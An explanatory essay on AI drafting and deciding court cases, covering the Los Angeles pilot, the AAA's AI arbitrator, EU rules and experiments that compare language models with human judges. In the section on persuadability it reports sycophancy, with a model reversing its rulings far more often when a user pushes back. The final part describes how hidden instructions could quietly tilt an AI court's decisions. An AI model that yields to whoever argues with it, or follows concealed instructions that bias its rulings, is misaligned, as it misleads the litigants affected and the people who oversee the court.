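The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is the largest trial court in the United States. It has nearly 600 judges and other judicial officers and receives about 1.2 million cases a year, or roughly 2,000 per officer. In February 2026 it began testing software from Learned Hand, a company that makes AI only for courts. About half a dozen civil judges have access to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The contract is worth about $314,000 and runs into early 2027.

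Suppose a customer sues a company, and the company asks for summary judgment, a decision by the judge without a trial on the grounds that the important facts are not in dispute. Both sides file arguments and evidence, often hundreds of pages, which the judge or a member of staff uploads. The tool, which combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, organises the record, researches the law and analyses the arguments in a format designed for that type of motion. According to Learned Hand's announcement of the project, every output links to its source in the case file.

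The tool can also draft a tentative ruling, using samples of the judge's earlier writing to match the style. California judges often publish a tentative ruling before a hearing so that the parties know what to argue about. A process called Deep Verify then compares each sentence of the draft with the material it cites. The court requires judges to review and edit the draft before they adopt it.

The links should make invented cases fairly easy to catch. They are less useful for omissions, because an argument that the summary leaves out has no link. To notice it, the judge would have to read the papers, and the tool appeals to judges mainly because they don't have time to do that. Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company, remembers cases sitting on his desk for nearly a year when he was a law clerk because he didn't have five spare hours to read the motions. If checking a draft took one hour,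 a judge could deal with five such motions in the time one takes now. But most of that saving would come from not reading the papers. A judge who still read everything would save time only on research and writing.

Klapper's best argument is that judges have always relied on clerks and research attorneys, who leave things out too. He also says that his software may be biased but that people can test it, which is harder to do with a clerk. This is a fair point, although his company had not published the results of its own tests by May 2026, according to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. Clerks also make different mistakes, but if hundreds of judges used the same tool, they could all miss the same kind of argument, and an appeal court using it might miss that argument again.

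The Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, worries that a judge who sees a proposed ruling first will be drawn towards it. He says drafts by human assistants have this effect too. A judge outside the pilot told the Los Angeles Times that even a rejected draft becomes a reference point for what the judge decides next.

It is not clear how much the tool has affected real cases. In March the newspaper reported that judges had started using it. In May the court told CalMatters that it was testing the tool only on motions that judges had already decided, and that it was months or even years away from adopting such a tool. But the contract allows tests on live cases and includes a plan to try the tool in criminal, family and probate divisions.

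The criminal matters it covers include motions to suppress evidence and requests from convicted people to reopen their cases. Two senior judges told colleagues at a lunch in March that the tool might also help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions and sentences they believe resulted from racial bias. According to one judge who was there, it could generate a tentative decision on whether a prisoner's petition should proceed. Klapper and the court's chief executive denied having such a plan, but the court confirmed that the contract permits it. Prisoners are an obvious group to start with if the aim is to save time, since they file many petitions and can do little about how the court handles them.

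### What litigants learn about it

The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. Since Los Angeles judges have to edit every draft, a ruling that follows that court's procedure might never require disclosure. Under state rules, judges should consider disclosing their use of generative AI but don't have to. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether the people suing knew about AI tests on their cases.

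A losing party may therefore read a ruling in the judge's usual style without learning that software wrote the first draft. Telling both sides would take almost no effort and would let them look for omitted arguments, which they could do faster than the judge because they know their own case.

Michigan's Supreme Court uses the same product for a different purpose. A spokesman said the court uses it to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. Learned Hand (2025) announced that the court signed a contract in August 2025, after a pilot in which users compared the tool's work with the court's own work on past cases.

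Summarizing these applications can affect outcomes, though it may sound less ambitious than drafting rulings. A supreme court usually refuses most of them, and on questions of state law no higher court can correct it. If a summary makes an unusual case look ordinary, the case could end there. So a tool's position on the scale of delegation is only a rough guide to its influence.

### An arbitrator with a human signature

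In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private person decide their dispute, and courts will normally enforce the result, called an award. The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit that organises such cases, opened its "AI arbitrator" to the public on 3 November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association built it with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 earlier awards, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*.

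Both sides upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and each side can correct the summary of its own submission. The system then produces a timeline and an account of the whole case, which the parties can comment on. A human arbitrator reads the account and the comments and decides which issues need an answer. The system analyses those issues, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft if necessary, then signs and issues the award.

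According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft. They can correct its account of their case, which litigants in Los Angeles can't do, but they can't challenge its reasoning before the award is final. They also can't tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote the draft or barely changed it.

Despite its name, the AI arbitrator is a decision-support tool. It has had few customers. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and cases that finish 20 to 25 per cent sooner. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes these figures to early testing, so they are better read as a forecast.

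Agreement is a good safeguard when two building firms of similar size choose how to settle an invoice dispute. It protects people less when a company writes arbitration into its standard terms, as many American employers and sellers do. The association plans to extend the system to other industries and larger claims. If it reached employment or consumer contracts, a worker with no bargaining power might have to agree to it to get the job.

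A Canadian court has set aside an arbitration award for relying too heavily on AI, apparently the first time this has happened. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the difficulty of detecting such reliance when an award contains no glaring errors, such as invented cases.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

The most famous example of automated adjudication is based on a mistaken report. In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story within days. Buckland also repeated it, giving the limit for claims as €7,000, and described such judges as probably inevitable.

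In the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), an official called the Wired article misleading and wrote that the public sector had never had a project "or even an ambition" to develop an AI judge. The ministry was using machine learning only to transcribe hearings and anonymise judgments, though it did not rule out later using AI to assist judges.

It did plan to automate a much simpler procedure, the order for payment. A creditor asks the court to order a debtor to pay a sum of money. If the debtor doesn't object in time, the court can issue an enforceable order without a trial. If the debtor objects, the creditor has to prove the debt in ordinary proceedings. Officials in a single department handled all these cases. Their software already generated and sent the documents, which needed no signature, and the ministry thought the procedure could eventually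 run by itself.

That would still be a large share of the courts' work, since the ministry put payment orders at about half of all civil cases. Court statistics cited by the law firm NJORD show 45,566 applications for payment orders in 2020, compared with 33,658 other civil matters. According to Stuff, Estonia now has a semi-automated system for money claims up to €7,000, which human clerks oversee. This may well be the payment order procedure.

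Germany has gone further with much older technology. Its courts have issued payment orders largely by computer for decades, without examining whether the debtor owes the money. The program doesn't weigh evidence, so it doesn't require AI. A debtor who objects can have a judge decide the case.

Such a system treats silence as agreement. That is reasonable for most unpaid phone bills, but some people don't open the letter, don't understand it or are too frightened to reply. Requiring people to object to a machine's decision can do a lot of harm when the underlying claims are wrong, as they often were in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments.

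### Pensions, benefits and damages

In England, Geoffrey Vos proposed a public discussion about going further. In a speech in November 2024, when he was the country's second most senior judge, he described a spectrum of decisions that AI might soon make or help to make. At one end were "broadly mechanical" ones, such as the amount of a pension or benefit, or an injured person's damages for lost earnings. He thought using AI for these would probably save time and money, but asked whether it would violate essential human rights. Stuff reports that a year later he called for a serious debate about which rights people should keep.

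These were questions for debate, and the official guidance for judges remains much more cautious. It accepts AI for preparatory work such as summarising and translating documents, but recommends against using it to make decisions.

The researcher from Galway opposes Vos's idea because it could create two kinds of justice, with human judges for some people and machines for others. The researcher also points out that somebody has to decide which cases are mechanical, and that a dispute which looks simple on paper may matter enormously to the person who brought it.

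The objection is strong, but delay also harms people. A claimant facing a year's wait for a judge to correct an arithmetic mistake might much prefer a machine that corrects it today. If the law supplies a formula and nobody disputes the facts, a human adds little. But many benefit cases depend on facts such as whether a claimant is fit to work or really lives alone.

An automated economy would make it more important which cases are given to machines. If most people lived on public income, disputes over benefits would matter most to them, and these are among the first that Vos would consider automating. Disputes between owners over companies and contracts would probably stay with human judges for longer, because they are complicated and the parties can afford to insist on a human judge. A right to take any automated decision to a human judge would remove much of this difference, if the judge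 had time to hear the case.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act allows AI in courtrooms but classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain a human one, but a preamble guides interpretation and doesn't create a separate rule.

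These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). European courts can therefore adopt drafting tools for another year before developers must meet the requirements.

The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) show which uses of AI in courts would be classified as high risk.

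| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | Yes |
| Drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders | Yes |
| Reads the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply | Yes |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | Yes |
| Searches case law by keyword | No |
| Transcribes hearings | No |
| Assigns cases by judges' specialism and workload | No |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it has not addressed | No |

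The Commission treats payment orders strictly, considering how simple they are, but its treatment of case assignment looks too relaxed, given how much judges differ. It regards case assignment as administration that doesn't affect justice in individual cases, unless the system also makes legal assessments such as whether the court has jurisdiction. A government could use software in this category to gain considerable influence over a court. Transcription is also exempt, even though the Commission accepts that a faulty transcript could affect someone's fundamental rights.

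Arbitration falls under the same rules because its awards are legally binding, while mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement generally doesn't. Amendments from 2025 go further for consumer disputes handled outside the courts, where the parties must be told if the process uses automated means and can ask for a human to review the outcome. A European consumer in such a dispute would therefore have a clearer right to know about the software than someone suing in Los Angeles.

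### American errors and remedies

The United States has no comparable federal law. Limits on how courts use AI come mainly from court policies, appeals and judicial discipline. California requires its courts to adopt a policy before they use generative AI, and most of its superior courts have done so.

Policies don't always prevent mistakes. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued and later withdrew orders with serious factual errors that came from generative AI. After a Senate inquiry began, they explained that a law clerk in Wingate's chambers and an intern in Neals's had used the tools, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual checks. A judge's signature is supposed to guarantee that the judge has considered the ruling, but on these orders it gave little assurance of that. The errors came to light because they were blatant,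 and a ruling that cited real cases but ignored a good argument would have attracted much less attention.

A litigant named Phillips sued a state judge personally in federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case. Judges normally have absolute immunity from civil lawsuits over their judicial acts, even when they act maliciously. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegated the whole decision had acted without jurisdiction.

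On 12 August 2026 the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, on the ground of judicial immunity. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, that the dispute concerned a case before the judge being sued, and that nothing suggested the events had happened outside that judge's chambers. She held that immunity would apply however the judge had produced the ruling, so she didn't decide whether the allegation was true, as the law professor Eugene Volokh explains in *Reason*.

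The result can be defended, because if losing parties could sue judges over how they reached their rulings, the richest and most powerful losers would sue most often, and judges would have reason to fear them. Volokh notes that litigants can still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint. But both are hard to do if the litigant doesn't know that AI was involved, and an appeal court mostly examines whether the ruling was legally correct, so it might never ask who wrote it.

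## How AI systems decide cases compared with human judges

When a judge signs a ruling that AI has drafted, the result may depend on how the AI decides cases. Researchers have studied this by giving AI systems and people the same cases. Because competent judges often disagree, most of these experiments measure something narrower than whether a ruling is right, such as whether it follows the stated law or whether irrelevant facts change it.

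### Bail in New York

The best-known early comparison, which did not use a language model, concerned bail. A judge who sets bail has to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built a program to predict this from information the judges also had, such as the defendant's criminal record and current charge. Their data covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and they tested the program on more than 100,000 cases kept out of its training. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) reports their simulations of what would have happened if the program had made the decisions. In the table, "crime" includes missing a court date.

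| What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|
| Share of defendants in jail | Crime falls by 14.4% to 24.7% |
| Crime | Jailing falls by 18.5% to 41.9% |
| Share of defendants in jail, with equal release rates for all races | Crime falls by 23% |
| Crime, in another simulation | 40.8% fewer Black and 44.6% fewer Hispanic defendants go to jail |

Winter cites the law professor Cass Sunstein, who thinks judges pay too much attention to the current charge. They release some dangerous defendants who face minor charges and jail some safe ones who face serious charges. Inconsistency also seems to be part of the problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that a program trained only to predict judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a program copies the mistakes that judges share, but not those that vary from one judge or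 day to the next.

The figures are estimates, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. They also assume that the program decides every case. When real courts adopted risk scores, the results were much less impressive. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score, but the law professor Megan Stevenson found that they gradually went back to their old habits. *Man and machine* reports that recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points-based score that many American courts use, were wrong more often than judges' own decisions and were unnecessarily harsh on cash bail. The data came from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where showing judges the score did not make their decisions more accurate.

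A good enough program can probably predict better than a judge, though the scores that courts use may not. Bail decisions are unusually easy to check because a released defendant either turns up in court or doesn't, while most legal questions have no such outcome.

### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

*Formalism* means deciding by the stated legal rule even where sympathy or fairness favours a different outcome. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, was more formalist than human judges. They gave it an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students.

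According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the appeal came from a real case at the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers wrote four versions of the appeal, varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent, the only factor of the two that should have affected the result.

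Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had little effect on them. The reverse was true of GPT-4o and the students. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to behave more like a human judge, but none worked. Only about eight of the 31 judges read each of the four versions of the case, so the size of sympathy's effect on the judges is uncertain.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary dispute. It repeated an experiment from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide a fictional car accident case. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Only one of the two states capped the damages, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. The method for choosing depended on where the court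 sat.

| Court | How it chooses the law | Answer that counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | A fixed rule: the law of the place where the accident happened | The state of the accident |
| South Dakota | A flexible standard: the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute | The state where both parties lived |

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

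"Correct" here means only that the ruling followed the law as the experimenters read it. Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. South Dakota's law on the point is also somewhat unsettled. Neither reason excuses a judge who ignores Wyoming's fixed rule. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

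The experiment varied which party was more sympathetic, and this made no detectable difference, so the judges do not seem to have been bending the law to help the more deserving side. Klerman and Spamann found that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published, they add that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to apply the older rule about the place of the accident. Awarding full compensation might reflect a view about fairness, but using the wrong test looks more like habit or a mistake.

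The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who normally have clerks to research technical points like this. A draft of the original study had also been public since 2021, so GPT-5 may have been trained on it. Still, a perfect score on a question that half the judges got wrong is strong evidence that current AI can apply a clear rule to agreed facts. It is weaker evidence of how AI would perform in trials, where the parties often dispute the facts.

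### Law or justice

Neither of these cases involved an obviously unjust rule. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments using short descriptions of cases in which applying the rule conflicted with doing justice in the circumstances. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, some of them judges, made about 50,000 decisions in total.

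People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their stated reasons. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The models became somewhat less rigid when prompted to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do instead of deciding for themselves, but they were still far more rigid than people.

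The models' formalism depends on the instructions they receive. A model may need someone to tell it in advance that cruelty matters and how much weight to give it, whereas a human judge told to "follow the law" still notices when the result is cruel.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with different backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. These simulated jurors formed early impressions that were hard to shift, and decided partly by ideology or by affinity with the defendant. An emotional statement from the defendant could help or backfire. Models can therefore reproduce partisan and emotional judgement when prompted to play a character, though they leave it out when prompted to act as a judge.

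### Whether judges should sometimes break the rules

Posner thinks the judges' departures from the law may be a strength. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said in an April 2026 lecture that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, experience teaches judges to recognise when a rule produces a result nobody wanted.

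He also doubts that AI can learn this from the material it trains on. Published opinions give the official reasons for a ruling, which may leave out what actually moved the judge. A model trained on them learns how judges justify their decisions without learning how they reach them. The reasons a model gives for its own ruling may not be what produced that ruling either. (Neither, of course, may a judge's.)

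Eighteenth-century English juries are a good example of useful rule-breaking. Stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house then carried the death penalty, so juries that wanted to spare a thief would value the goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were really worth. A system that applied the law strictly would have sentenced those thieves to death.

The reply is that discretion also lets in bias, because a judge who can show mercy will show more of it to some people than to others. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study which found that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A more famous study found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 per cent of requests just after a meal break and almost none just before the next one, though other researchers argue that its analysis left out important factors.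 Winter thinks that AI only has to treat people more equally than judges do, and that the judges' record is poor.

The experiments with federal judges support the reply somewhat better than Posner and Saran's argument, which depends on judges departing from the law when the law is bad. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges responded to a description that had no bearing on the legal question. In the car accident case, nearly half of their answers were wrong, with no sign that the errors helped the more deserving party. Katz and Zamir's results are more favourable to human judgement, because their participants weighed justice in cases where it was at stake.

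The disagreement matters for people without labour leverage. Suppose a government passes a law that ends public income for anyone convicted of joining an illegal protest. Some human judges would read the law narrowly, look for procedural faults or delay the cases, while a formalist system would apply it to everyone straight away.

Human judges can't be relied on to resist unjust laws. In his 1975 book *Justice Accused*, the legal scholar Robert Cover described American judges who hated slavery but still sent escaped slaves back to their owners, because they believed the law required it. Applying the law strictly can also restrain a ruler as well as help him. If he wanted to cut off one troublesome critic without changing the law, a strict system would not allow it, whereas a lenient or frightened judge might find a way to. But strictness offers people little protection from a ruler who can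 change the law.

### How far good arguments sway AI

Strictness gives less guidance in hard cases, where each side has a plausible reading of the law. A judge then has to listen to both sides without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how well AI does this, using 15 real cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

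Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty set-ups acted as judges, some of them different models and others the same model with more or less time to reason. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side. Each advocate's side was random, so if only the merits of the case mattered, each would have won about half the time. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

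Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the two sides, which should never change a ruling. In another test, they asked each judge for a decision without any arguments, then gave it one argument for the opposite result. The table shows five of the set-ups.

| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Ruling changes when the order is reversed | Ruling changes after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
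| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 with reasoning | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*The last two columns are for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5 nano scored as the most independent judge on the first measure, probably because it was too weak to tell which argument was better. More than half its rulings changed with the order of the arguments. The large commercial models did much better on the other two measures, but their rulings still depended on who spoke first in one case out of nine. That would be a scandal in a human court if anyone could detect it. Courts can detect it in AI by running every case in both orders, which costs very little.

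How a court presents an argument to a model can also matter more than the argument's content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 per cent of cases when it read an opposing argument, but in 55 per cent when the same argument came as a user's reply to its first answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Presenting both sides to the model largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. The problem might return if a judge argues with a drafting tool about its draft.

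No human judges took this test, so it is unclear whether they would be harder to sway than the AI judges. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as did the AI judges. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the AI judges seem to respond to something that these readers didn't value.

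Arguments based mainly on a law's text won more often than those based on its purpose. This fits the evidence of formalism, but it may also be because advocates turn to a law's purpose when its text is against them.

Rich litigants already hire better lawyers. AI judges could increase that advantage, since a company with access to the same model could test thousands of drafts and file the one that won most often. If the model was public and cheap to run, poorer litigants could do this too, and would be closer to equality than they are now. A secret model that only one side could test would be the worst arrangement.

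### Victims and prestige

In a smaller study, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested whether five models share some well-known human biases. Liu gave the models pairs of stories that differed in one irrelevant detail and compared the results with earlier research on people. Liu wrote the study while in high school and usually ran each story only ten times per model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

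People tend to think better of someone's character after that person has been wronged, and the models did so at least as strongly. In one story, a classmate either returned a student's iPad or broke it. On a nine-point scale, the models rated the student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher when the classmate broke the iPad, while people rated it 0.5 points higher. Research also finds that people think less of a sexual assault victim who had consented to some intimacy beforehand, but the models that answered showed no sign of this.

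Prestige mostly influenced the models less than it influenced people. In the research on people, juries made a prestigious company pay three times as much as an ordinary one for the same discrimination. For four of the five models, the multiple was between about 1.6 and 2.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human figure. Whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State also influenced the models much less than it influenced people.

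A victim's suffering affected these models, while sympathy had no effect on GPT-4o's rulings. This may be because Liu asked the models to rate a person's character, whereas Posner and Saran asked for a legal decision. A model could have a bias of this kind that affects its rulings only where the law leaves room for judgement, such as in setting damages or sentences.

Liu's results also show that AI is not always consistent. In the discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anything from $20 million to $325 million on the same facts. Ratings of how likely a death sentence was ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. Models seem to be most consistent when the law supplies an answer, and their answers can vary widely when they have to pick a number themselves.

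### When every judge gives the same answer

Most studies nevertheless find that models vary much less than people. Katz and Zamir found this in their six experiments. *Generative Gap Filling* found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the models came from different families and the prompt wording varied.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, looked for the same pattern in questions about what is "reasonable", a word the law uses to avoid fixing a number. They asked 26 models 25 such questions, 20 times each, and surveyed 500 members of the public. About half of the respondents gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal.

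On most questions the models' typical answers were close to people's, but much more tightly bunched. Almost every model's answer was that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat. Most of their answers for the price of a demonstration permit were exactly $50, while people's answers varied widely. The models in effect turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule. There were exceptions, including the detention of immigrants, where the models' answers varied more than people's.

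Patel and colleagues also noticed that the models tended to favour governments and companies. The table shows the median answers to some of the questions on which they based this impression.

| What amount is reasonable? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| A police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
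| A ban on an ex-employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

These differences are worrying for anyone who expects to face the government in a court that uses AI, though they may have an innocent explanation. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, so many models may simply have repeated that figure, which the members of the public probably didn't know. If so, the tilt towards the government is another effect of formalism, since governments write the laws. The models also set a lower price for the demonstration permit than people tended to, which favours protesters. Patel and colleagues did not design their questions to detect political bias, and they present the result as preliminary.

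The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other groups. The differences were small, but they would recur in every case if a court always used the same model.

Agreement between different companies' models is less dependable. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. The systems were advising one party, not ruling on a case, but the results suggest that a court's choice of software alone could settle a whole class of disputes.

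Uniformity is fair in the sense that two people with the same case get the same result, but it also changes the effect of a decision-maker's mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people have similar claims to a public income, and each judge or AI system has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the rule and rejecting every claim it hears. The table compares three ways of deciding the claims.

| Who decides | Wrong rulings on average | Chance that more than half the claimants lose wrongly |
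|---|---|---|
| 100 judges who make mistakes independently | 1,000 | Almost zero |
| One AI system | 1,000 | 10% |
| A majority of three AI systems that make mistakes independently | 280 | 2.8% |

Judges and a single system make the same number of mistakes on average, but the system's mistakes all come at once. Adding two more systems helps only if they fail in different cases. If all three were trained on the same material and shared a misreading, a majority vote would be no more accurate than one system alone.

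Disagreement between judges helps expose mistakes. If ten judges reject a type of claim and ninety accept it, claimants who lose can cite similar cases that succeeded, and an appeal court can settle the question. If a single AI system decides every case and rejects that type of claim, claimants have no successful case to cite.

On the other hand, a uniform error is easier to study and correct. *Generative Gap Filling* argues that researchers can measure how uncertain a model is, so that courts know when to distrust it. Researchers can run the same case through a model a thousand times, which they cannot do with a human judge. Once someone finds the error, they can correct all 10,000 rulings together. A large company that lost money through such an error would soon pay somebody to look for it, but if the error cost each claimant a few pounds a week, perhaps none of them could afford to.

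## Who controls a court that runs on AI

When one AI system decides thousands of cases, whoever controls it can influence all of them at once. A ruler who wants different rulings from thousands of human judges has to persuade, frighten or replace them one by one, and some of them will probably complain in public.

### Points of control

Several organisations would probably each control part of a court that runs on AI. The table shows seven points at which somebody could change the results, and what protects a human judge at each.

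| Point of control | Who would probably hold it | Nearest protection for human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Court administrators or a justice ministry | Appointment procedures that involve several bodies |
| Training | The company that makes the model | Judges trained at different universities and in different jobs |
| Standing instructions | The company and the administrators | Rules against telling a judge privately how to decide |
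| Updates | The company | Secure tenure and salary |
| Legal sources supplied | A database company or the administrators | Judges and both parties can look up the law themselves |
| Appeal | A higher court, perhaps using the same system | Different judges, who read public reasons |
| Enforcement | The government | None, beyond the government's reasons for obeying |

The protections for judges and AI models probably differ most in how easily each can be replaced. US federal judges hold office for life during good behaviour, so a president who dislikes their rulings usually has to wait for them to retire or die. A company can replace a model overnight without having to show that the old one did anything wrong, and the new version may decide some cases differently under the same name.

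American judges are independent as individuals, but the judiciary as a whole depends on politicians. The journal Judicature points out that Congress decides whether lower federal courts exist, how much money they get and which cases they may hear. A court that ran on AI would still depend on politicians for its budget and powers, but it would no longer have independent human judges.

Standing instructions are text that a model receives before every case. Suppose an administrator adds an instruction to accept a government agency's figures whenever the evidence is evenly balanced. If the evidence is evenly balanced in 2,000 of 10,000 benefit cases, the model will decide those 2,000 for the government. A minister who sent the same request to every judge in the country would cause a scandal, but the model's rulings need not mention the instruction.

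Training is harder to inspect because it leaves no written instructions to read. Companies may also keep their methods secret. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* reports that more than 20 American jurisdictions used the COMPAS risk score in bail and sentencing although its algorithm was a trade secret.

Even an honest choice of legal sources can change how an AI system interprets the law. According to *La transformation numérique de la justice* (2025), a model trained on millions of published decisions may give too much weight to routine lower-court rulings because they are numerous, and too little to the rarer judgments that settle a principle. The French report it discusses considered every use of AI as a decision aid unacceptable and called for sovereign control over where the courts' systems and data are hosted.

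Courts could take the choice of supplier away from ministers. In New York, a technology division within the state court system controls the AI tools that judges and staff use, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). Judges there may delegate drafting to AI but not judgement. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) are open to letting each judge choose a model. They worry more about a big technology company's product coming to dominate the whole judiciary. Central vetting keeps out bad tools, but it also creates one office that a government or a supplier would have reason to capture.

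An AI court can publish reasons for its rulings, as human judges do. In both cases the stated reasons may not be the real ones, since they would not mention a secret instruction to the model or a threatening phone call to the judge. They are still useful in both cases, because a losing party can show an appeal court where they go wrong.

### Nine judges and nine copies

Suppose nine judges hear a case against the government, and each has a 10 per cent chance of yielding to pressure, whatever the others do. The chance that at least five yield, giving the government a majority, is about 0.09 per cent, or one case in 1,100. If nine copies of one model hear the case instead, they yield together because they have the same training and instructions, so the chance of a majority yielding is 10 per cent.

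| Chance that each one yields | A majority of nine independent judges yields | Nine copies of one model yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% | 10% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 70% |

Having several independent judges protects a court when each judge is unlikely to yield to pressure. If nine judges each have a 30 per cent chance of yielding, a majority will yield about 10 per cent of the time, so the panel is about as safe as a single model with a 10 per cent chance. But if each judge is more likely than not to yield, the panel is less safe than a single model with the same chance, because the judges who resist are usually outvoted. A ruler can also raise all nine chances at once by threatening to abolish the court. The comparison therefore favours human judges mainly in countries where judges are already reasonably safe from such threats.

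The usual threats have no effect on a model, so it might be less likely than a judge to yield. But a government with its own copy of the model could privately try instructions until one worked, whereas somebody would notice if it tried one threat after another on a judge.

### Whether anyone would defend the court

Winter expects an AI court to lose its independence even if nobody tampers with it. His argument concerns systems that match or surpass human judges at everything judges do. He argues that a court without human judges would have less democratic legitimacy, so legislatures would feel justified in writing more specific laws that left it little discretion. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the legislature for designing the law badly or choosing a biased system. Even parties that supported judicial independence might then give in to public pressure and narrow the court's discretion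 further.

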